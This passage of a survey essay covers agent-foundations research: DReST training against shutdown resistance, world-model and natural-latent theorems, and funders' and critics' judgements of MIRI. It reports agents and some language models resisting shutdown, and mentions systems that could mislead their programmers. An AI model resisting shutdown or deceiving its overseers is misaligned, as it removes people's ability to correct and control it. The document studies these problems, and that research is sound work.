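| | Value if it runs one day | Value if it runs ten days | Ordinary expected value |
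|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk of shutdown | 5 | 50 | 27.5 |
| Resist shutdown | 4 | 49 | 44.5 |

An ordinary maximiser resists because ten days are worth much more than one. An agent that ignores the probabilities of the two lengths compares 5 with 4 for one day and 50 with 49 for ten days. Resisting is worse in both cases, so the agent doesn't resist.

This argument depends on the agent losing units by disabling the button. If the agent gained 1 unit instead, it would get 6 and 51 and would disable the button, as the utility-indifferent agent does. The proposal therefore removes the motive to resist shutdown in order to run longer, but not every reason to interfere with a button.

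The training method, DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories), lowers the reward for history lengths the agent has already chosen. In a simplified version, an agent plays the same game twice without remembering the first time. Doing the task perfectly earns 1, or ½ if the agent repeats the length it chose before. An agent that always picks the longer history earns 1.5 over the two games. One that tosses a coin to choose between two lengths earns 1.75 on average, and no other way of choosing does better. The reward depends on how close the agent comes to the best possible result for the chosen length, so a longer history doesn't earn more just because it gives the agent more time.

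*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes 2026 work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who used DReST to train deep reinforcement-learning agents in gridworlds, simple simulated worlds made of squares. They scored the agents on Neutrality, which is high when an agent chooses evenly at random among the available lengths, and on Usefulness, which measures how well it pursues its goal at each length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both, and the researchers concluded that the method may be a promising way to remove resistance to shutdown.

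Here a condition from a theorem became the training target, which is a closer connection than an analogy. But the theorem applies to agents that actually have the required preferences, and choosing at random between lengths in a gridworld is only indirect evidence of that. A trained agent could choose at random in familiar games and still resist shutdown in a situation its training didn't cover.

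Researchers have begun testing language models for resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks led some leading models to resist. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes how to turn any recorded sequence of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, and cites both the 2015 requirements and Thornley's work. These tests address the problem that Soares and colleagues stated, but a developer could run them without using any of the theorems. A non-exhaustive search found no tests of DReST on language models.

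## Theorems about world models and shared concepts

Quantilizers and DReST are proposals for how to build an agent. Another group of theorems assumes an agent that already performs well and shows what it must have learned. The best-known early example is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their result is much weaker than the title. Under several strong assumptions, the best regulator always responds to a given state of the system in the same way, and they counted this fixed response as a model. But a device that gives the same response to every state can also meet this condition.

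John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who publishes mainly on LessWrong, discussed this weakness in a 2021 post, *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. That year he also coined the term "selection theorem" for a result that can be used to infer an agent's internal structure from how well it performs.

### A causal model from switching points

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proved a more precise result. A causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probabilities of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention changes how one variable depends on its causes without changing how the others depend on theirs. Levine's example is a thermostat that someone has rewired to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat calls for heat, gets cold air and calls for more heat. An agent that kept succeeding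 through changes like this would need to know what causes what.

In the theorem, an agent makes a single decision and receives a known utility. Interventions can set any variable to a constant, apply some other fixed function to its value, hide some of the agent's observations, or randomly mix these changes. The agent knows which intervention is in force. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret is at most δ under every such intervention, its policy determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. The model is exact when δ is zero, and its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

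The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Levine illustrates it with an agent that chooses between two treatments, and some numbers show how it works. Suppose a simulated patient has strain 0 or strain 1 of an infection, and the agent can't tell which. Treatment A cures only strain 0, treatment B cures only strain 1, and a cure is worth 1. An experimenter wants to find p, the agent's implicit estimate of how often patients have strain 1. With probability α she sets the strain to 1, and otherwise she leaves it alone. The chance of strain 1 is then α + (1 − α)p, and the agent should switch from A to B when this reaches ½. If it switches at α*, then

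p = (½ − α*) / (1 − α*).

A switch at 0.375 gives an estimate of 0.125/0.625 = 0.2, although the agent has never stated one.

The experimenter can also find out whether the agent believes vaccination affects the strain by repeating the test with every patient vaccinated and then with none. If the agent switches at 0.375 in the first case and at about 0.167 in the second, its estimates are 0.2 and 0.4. She set the vaccinations herself, so the difference can't reflect what sort of patient chooses to get vaccinated, and so the agent's decisions show a belief that vaccination has a causal effect on the strain.

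The full proof repeats this procedure for every variable, starting with those that affect the utility directly and working back along the arrows. The proof fails in environments with exact coincidences. For example, a variable might change how much the utility varies without changing its average, so no intervention on it would alter the best decision. An environment with randomly chosen probabilities has probability zero of containing such a coincidence.

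Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret policies for these interventions. They tested the extraction method on simulated data from 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden variables, and measured how the error changed with regret.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't change the environment variables that affect its utility. This is true of classifying an image but not of steering a robot. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove the restriction, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, does so.

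### A world model from long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that do change their environment, and tests them with new goals instead of new environments. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and these transition probabilities are the world model.

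A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. Suppose that on every goal of this kind the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability P, the policy then determines an estimate whose error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

A robot pushing a door that opens 30% of the time can illustrate where the estimate comes from. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, and it must commit to one before it starts. Over 100 pushes, the door must open either at most r times or more than r times. An ideal robot chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches 30, the median number of openings. Dividing 30 by the number of pushes gives an estimate of about 0.3. A less reliable robot may switch earlier or later, so its choices give only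 a range.

Because the error shrinks like 1/√n, long goals can make up for poor performance. With P = 0.3 and n = 101, an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one has an error of at most 0.07. For an agent that succeeds only 10% as often, the limit is 0.20, but it falls to 0.02 at n = 10,001. The guarantee is much weaker, relative to the probability, for rare events. With P = 0.001 and n = 101, the limit for the 90% agent is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so a capable agent could be badly wrong about rare accidents.

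The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the next step, and Richens and colleagues proved that no such result is possible for them. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and that reveals almost nothing about the probabilities.

Adapting to new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the state records whether there is smoke and whether there is fire. An agent that can predict the next state from the current one can plan for any goal without knowing whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire within a single state. It would need to know this if someone installed a smoke machine, to predict whether the machine would also cause fire.

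### The meaning of "contain"

In both theorems, the agent "contains" a model in the sense that someone who can query its policy can calculate one. Neither theorem shows that the model exists inside the agent as a separate part or in any particular form. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal and every history would also contain a world model. Richens and colleagues accept that their result doesn't show whether the agent plans with the model or what it knows in any deeper sense.

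Interpretability research can provide evidence about the form of a world model. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in Othello and found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered the representation, the network's predictions changed to match. Interpretability can also reveal knowledge that isn't evident from an agent's policy, since an agent with a good world model may plan badly and fail at the goals that the theorem uses to recover the model.

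The test goals are also somewhat circular. The door goal is in effect a bet on whether the door opens more than r times in 100, so an agent that does well on all such bets has already answered the experimenter's question. Richens and colleagues can reply that any fully general agent should be able to handle goals this simple. That is a fair defence, but it limits the theorem to agents that are good at these particular goals, and a system can be very useful without being good at them.

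*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes the betting explicit and accepts this consequence. It shows that an agent needs different internal structure to do well on different families of tests, and that no such theorem can prove that an agent distinguishes situations its goals never test.

### Weaker assumptions and trained networks

Real networks don't satisfy the assumptions of the 2025 theorem, which requires the agent to follow a deterministic policy and see the full state of its environment. The bound on failure, δ, must also hold for every test goal, so a network that does well on most goals but fails completely on one has a δ of 1, which makes the bound useless.

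Richens and colleagues tested how much this matters in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on increasingly long records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but a simplified version of the extraction method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error again fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04. They retrained the agents ten times to estimate the uncertainty.

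Nayebi supplied a theory for this pattern by replacing the worst case with an average and allowing random policies. Suppose the right side of a bet wins 80% of the time. An agent that picks the wrong side with probability w loses a fraction 0.75w of the best achievable success rate, so a 3% loss means it picks wrongly 4% of the time. If the right side wins only 51% of the time, the agent could pick wrongly every time and lose only about 4%. Good average performance therefore shows that an agent can make the predictions that matter to its score, but it is little evidence that the agent can predict near coin flips.

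His theorems also cover agents that see only part of their environment. For these agents, simple bets show whether a probability is above or below ½ but may not reveal its value. Nayebi recovers the value by offering the agent a choice between the bet and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then varying that chance to find where the agent switches, as in the treatment example. He also proves that if two histories call for opposite confident bets, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must do badly on at least one. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) similarly extends the 2025 result to partially observed environments.

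*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports extracting a world model from Q-networks, which are neural networks that estimate the long-run value of each action. The networks controlled a simulated robot arm in a standard task called Reacher and were trained on only four goals, all about position. The Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the expected, discounted value of the next state, so the values and rewards for several goals together constrain what the next state can be. The researchers then trained new policies using the extracted model, and these were close to optimal on three goals that the original networks were not trained on.

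They also varied the depth and width of the networks. The rank correlation between a network's performance and the error in its extracted model was −0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.99 to −0.95. The correlation between a network's performance and the new policies' performance on unseen goals was 0.95. Larger networks may simply be better at everything, so these correlations don't show that performing well requires an accurate model. The method uses the networks' value estimates, whereas the 2025 theorem uses only the agent's choices.

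Neither experiment involved a language model, and the number of test goals that extraction requires is a serious obstacle to trying one. That number grows with the depth of the goals, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. Even 20 states, 5 actions and a depth of 50 require roughly 100,000 goals. The 2024 theorem assumes unlimited, exact access to the agent's policy. Nobody has worked out how many observed decisions would be enough, which Levine lists as a related open problem.

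### Descent from causal inference

Both world-model theorems came from Google DeepMind and rely mainly on tools from outside agent foundations. The 2024 paper uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with added nodes for decisions and utilities, and compares its theorem with results by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl. The 2025 paper combines reinforcement learning with a logic for describing sequences of events. Tom Everitt, who worked on both papers, knew the alignment literature well; in 2017 he had adapted quantilizers to corrupted rewards.

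Both papers refer to Wentworth's 2021 post when explaining what is wrong with the good regulator theorem. On the scale used for the other results, this counts as a citation, because the proofs don't depend on anything in the post. Nayebi borrowed more, describing his aim as closing a gap "in the sense of 'selection-style' arguments articulated by Wentworth" and calling his results selection theorems, but his proofs rely on standard methods from statistics and control.

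The theorems also fall outside a strict definition of agent foundations, because their agents are separate from the environment, as in the standard models, and don't have to predict themselves, as agents with reflective oracles do. The aim of this work is closer to the field's. The most ambitious hope on Rice and Manheim's list is a theory that predicts any advanced AI. A theorem about every agent that performs well enough, whatever its architecture, has the form such a theory would need, but it describes what the agent has learned, not what it will do.

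### Natural latents

Richens and Everitt assume that the experimenter knows which variables make up the environment. A machine might divide the world into different variables, and two models can make identical predictions while using quite different hidden variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's hidden variables must translate into another's.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and each explains the connection between them with a hidden, or latent, variable. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

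- *Mediation*: once its value is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out its value, and so is X₂ alone.

In a simple example, a bag holds balls that are either all red or all blue, and each ball has a random number on it. The observations are two balls from the bag. Alice's hidden variable is the colour of the bag. Once she knows the colour, she learns nothing more about one ball from seeing the other, and she can learn the colour from either ball. Bob's hidden variable is which of four factories filled the bag, two of which use red balls and two blue. The balls are also independent given his variable, and it determines Alice's because each factory uses only one colour. Alice's variable doesn't determine his, since red balls could have come from either of two factories.

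The theorem guarantees this translation for any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. The exact case has a short proof. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice's variable can be calculated from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two calculations always agree. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so Alice's variable has a single value for each value of Bob's.

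Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is fixed. For Alice's guarantee to cover this choice, X₁ must determine her variable, and by the same argument, so must X₂. Natural latents are therefore the only variables with the guarantee. If Alice's and Bob's variables are both natural latents, each determines the other.

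Many pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, but neither batch determines the bias exactly. The side that came up more often is usually the same in both batches, so it is nearly redundant, but it doesn't capture everything they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell proved versions of the theorem in which the conditions hold approximately and one variable nearly determines the other. Their example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas, which two distant regions share and which accounts for what they have in common.

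The guarantee still depends on Alice and Bob making the same predictions about the same two observations, which a person and a much more capable machine may not do. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people learn words from a few examples and that separately trained networks often develop similar representations. This evidence makes shared concepts plausible, but it doesn't show that they are natural latents.

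Nayebi reached a similar conclusion in a different way. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and their memories keep only the distinctions those tests require, then each agent's memory state determines the other's. Levine also describes Sam Eisenstat's condensation, an approach to the question of how an agent's concepts form from its predictive state, the part of its information that bears on what it expects to observe.

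## How funders, critics and the researchers themselves judged the results

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main causes include the risks of advanced AI, tried to judge whether MIRI's research was worth funding. The theorems described so far, from FairBot's cooperation to natural latents, don't settle that question.

### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best results of the previous eighteen months and received five. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, including logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth, a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about computations like their own. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It also consulted four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Daniel Dewey,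 its programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research was supposed to make AI safer.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The main exception was the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing all five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

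In 2016, the advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. According to Levine, by May 2026 AI systems could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours. Transformative AI from deep learning by 2036 therefore looks more likely than it did in 2016.

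Their verdict covers little of the work described in earlier sections, because the five results did not include the FairBot theorem, reflective oracles, quantilizers or the shutdown results. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff and wanted to avoid older papers that its adviser Christiano might have helped write. Logical induction got no external review because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. Only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, based on a presentation.

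MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its authors. If that was right, their reaction was weak evidence of whether MIRI had made such progress. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but saw no compelling alternative.

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Most of its reasons for making the award had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had described the problem of aligning AI with human values early and in detail, and it might draw more technical people into the field. MIRI's senior staff had also given a lot of time to the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its technical judgement,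 partly because Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, was the most optimistic of its advisers.

### A larger grant and a public critique

In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the first grant. The main new evidence was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

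The funder received one enthusiastic review, but its advisers' opinions, taken together, still left it sceptical that the research was valuable. It did become more confident that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. The grant is good evidence that a respected outsider admired logical induction, but much weaker evidence that anyone expected engineers to use it, because a funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a very large benefit.

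Dewey published his own assessment the same year. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying accounts of how an AI system should reason, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave a mature version of MIRI's theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other alignment work.

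His main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system. The closest existing theories were AIXI and Solomonoff's predictor. Nobody seemed to have applied them to real systems, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that AIXI inspired their work.

Dewey also saw the fact that few AI researchers supported the research as a point against it. He considered the explanation that MIRI worked outside universities and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He accepted this explanation for MIRI's decision theory, which he thought philosophers had undervalued. He mostly rejected it for the rest of the research, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and AI researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility.

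Finally, Dewey thought a more promising approach was to train a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano's writing. He still wanted MIRI's research to continue at about its existing size, since hardly anyone else would fund it and he thought a 10% chance was worth pursuing.

Soares replied that the theory was meant to prevent small early mistakes that become very hard to undo. He compared them to an early 1970s decision about how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He also thought AIXI was a poor precedent, because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. In his view, the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon better showed what basic theory can contribute.

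### MIRI's changing account of its work

MIRI moved its main effort away from agent foundations in 2017, the year of the larger grant. Its new projects were meant to build software on foundations easier to understand and align than those of current machine learning. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) defended both the old and new work as attempts at "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". For example, when he was ten, he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, as the best mathematicians of 1700 would have been. By twenty, he had learned concepts from later mathematicians that resolved the confusion.

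He said MIRI's contributions to deconfusion included logical induction, reflective oracles, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and early statements of the shutdown problem and the Löbian obstacle. He claimed only that logical induction gives "at least a clue" about why people say "probably" when they discuss mathematics. He conceded that, for the time being, people had to rely mostly on abstract argument to judge whether a result reduced confusion, with little support from practical demonstrations.

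In the same update, MIRI said it would keep much of its new research private by default. Outsiders could check the earlier work, and the new policy gave up that advantage. For example, Soares wrote that he had found a solution to the original tiling problem and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually", but readers could not confirm this from the announcement.

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research begun in 2017 had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in the private research to make it their main work. His assessment did not refer to agent foundations, and MIRI described Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of separating an agent from its environment, as some of its most interesting public work that year. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, but the private research had been MIRI's largest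 focus, so the grant does not show how Open Philanthropy judged the theorems.

MIRI began to reduce its alignment research at the end of 2020. In January 2024, it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it wanted governments to agree to halt work on smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's greater advantage and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators.

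The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, its leaders had considered changing the team's focus or sponsoring it as an independent group, but had decided that "parting ways made the most sense". Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote more bluntly that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

A commenter on the newsletter asked why MIRI, which wanted a pause in AI development, would stop sponsoring the research that a pause would make time for. A MIRI staff member answered that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, though he was glad that it existed. This suggests that MIRI dropped the team partly because its leaders thought other uses of their money were better, and not only because time was short.

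In December 2024, MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and the wider field's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI was criticizing the pace of the work, not retracting any theorem. Opinion within MIRI remained divided. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee speaking only for themselves called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency.

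### Ideal agents and trained networks

Critics point out that a valid theorem about an ideal agent is evidence about a trained network only if the network meets the theorem's conditions. Nobody has found FairBot's proof search or a logical inductor's market inside a language model. Defenders can accept this. Soares wrote in 2018 that the solutions were supposed to give developers a clearer view of the problem, and were never supposed to tell them directly how to build an aligned system. The two sides agree about what the theorems prove but disagree about whether understanding ideal agents helps people think about real ones.

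There is some evidence that a theorem can correct people's thinking. Most of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues questioned wrongly expected two bounded FairBots to defect, and learning the theorem would correct that belief. But the belief is about toy programs, so this doesn't show that an engineer who knows the theorem makes better decisions about a trained model.

The theorems about world models partly avoid the objection because they apply to any agent that performs well enough, but they draw too little on MIRI's programme to vindicate it.

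### The choice of problems

Another complaint is that MIRI chose problems because they were tractable or elegant. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged the role of tractability in their agenda, writing that the design of reliable agents gave rise to the "largest number of currently tractable research questions". Choosing tractable problems is normal in science, so the complaint matters only if there was no separate reason to think these problems important.

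Dewey asked Soares which failures a solution to any of the problems would prevent. Soares named several that he worried about, such as a system that learns to mislead its programmers, but wrote that there is usually no simple match between a problem and a failure. MIRI worked on logical uncertainty because any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must deal with it. That is a reason to think the topic is important, but it would justify almost any basic research on reasoning, so it does little to show that MIRI's formal versions of the problems were the right ones.

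### Late applications and informative failures

The FairBot theorem and the 2014 agenda are more than a decade old, and critics fault them for their lack of practical use. Defenders reply that basic mathematics often becomes useful only much later. Soares pointed to Archimedes, who anticipated parts of calculus long before anyone could teach it as a method, and to Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations.

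These examples show that a long delay is possible, but they include only ideas that succeeded. To estimate how often mathematical programmes find a use, one would also have to count those that nobody ever applied. MIRI would also find it hard to justify asking for patience. In a late 2023 poll, most of its researchers forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and the median was nine years, or about 2032. On that forecast, a theorem that becomes useful in 2080 would come too late. Soares had accepted this point in 2020, when he wrote that the field was "working under a deadline". Only people who expect AI to develop much more slowly, or governments to delay it, can argue that the results may still find a use in time.

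Defenders also argue that failing to solve a clearly stated problem is informative. The shutdown problem supports this argument, since Thornley developed his proposal from the requirements that the 2015 attempts had failed to meet.

Outsiders learned much less from MIRI's private research. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Outsiders could not find out either, because MIRI had not published the technical details of what it tried and where it broke down.

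### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Dewey said the evidence most likely to change his mind would be an attempt to apply a complete formal account of reasoning to an actual AI system. A good test would use the theory to predict how a trained system will fail, in a case where ordinary machine-learning experience suggests something else. Dragonevskiy came close to this when he used logical induction's limit on traders to predict what a language model would learn, but the prediction partly failed. A single result like this settles little, but several correct predictions would seriously weaken the critics' case.

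Someone who values the research only for deconfusion could reply that the researchers never promised such predictions. But the claim that the theorems clear up confusion about real systems also needs a test. For example, an experimenter could teach one group of engineers the theorems and another an equal amount of standard machine learning, give both groups the same flawed designs, and compare how many flaws each finds. If the first group did no better, the claim would be hard to maintain.

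According to MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant took over from Soares in forecasting how much progress MIRI would make in each research area that year. Such forecasts can show whether researchers understand how hard their problems are, but not whether solving those problems would make a trained system safer.

### The careers argument

Another defence of the programme is its effect on other researchers. Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason for its first grant, noting that MIRI had inspired or assisted some who seemed to be doing useful work. Dewey was less convinced that agent foundations itself was a good way to build the field, because so few AI researchers were interested in it.

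Christiano and Leike are the best-known examples. Christiano helped write the papers on FairBot, probabilistic truth and reflective oracles, and Leike was first author of the paper on the grain of truth problem. By February 2017 both worked at leading AI companies. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) describes Christiano as an OpenAI researcher pursuing different research directions from MIRI's. A copy published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reports that Leike, then at Google DeepMind, had become a research adviser to MIRI.

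Later that year, both co-wrote a paper on training agents from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. They also co-wrote, with Ouyang and others, a 2022 paper on using human feedback to train language models to follow instructions. Developers now use such methods widely, so people who had worked on agent foundations did help change machine-learning practice.

In its standard form, training from human feedback fits one model to people's choices and then trains a second model to score well according to the first. No step relies on Löb's theorem or on a reflective oracle. The method would work just as well even if every proof Christiano and Leike wrote about ideal agents had a fatal error, so their work on it does not show that they used those theorems.

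Christiano's ideas about learning from people were also a competing alternative to MIRI's research, and Dewey cited them as his main reason for thinking that agent foundations might be unnecessary. Amodei, another author of the 2017 paper, came to the same work by a different route. He had reviewed MIRI's results for Open Philanthropy but was not an author of any of the theorems described here.

A simpler explanation for these careers is that few organisations worked full-time on the risks of advanced AI in the early 2010s, so people who already cared about those risks were likely to encounter MIRI's research problems and later work on others. MIRI may still have helped by giving them colleagues or a reason to stay in the field. Showing that the mathematics mattered would require more specific evidence, such as notes or a first-hand account tracing part of the training method back to a theorem.

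### An invitation to mathematicians

Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026) shows that these results interest a mathematician who produced none of them. He begins with the FairBot theorem, which he calls "deeply surprising", and goes on to logical induction, world models and natural latents. His stated purpose is to recruit mathematicians to AI safety, so the survey is advocacy. He selects results that might attract them and does not try to judge whether the earlier theorems made any system safer. Two of his four main topics, the structure of learned features and the dynamics of training, directly concern neural networks.

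Levine is open about how much of the work he gave to language models. One of Anthropic's Claude models summarised about 100 papers and drafted the sections, which he edited extensively. Another Claude model wrote some 200 pages of open problems in one night. He asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to pick out the problems that were unsolved, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. The old complaint about choosing problems applies here too, because it is much easier to check that a problem is well posed than that its solution would matter.

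The audit also found a gap in the published proof of Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a repair, and in July 2026 Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. The gap had lasted seven years, since the theorem's publication in 2019, which suggests that few people had read the proof closely. People could agree that the gap needed fixing without agreeing about the future of AI.
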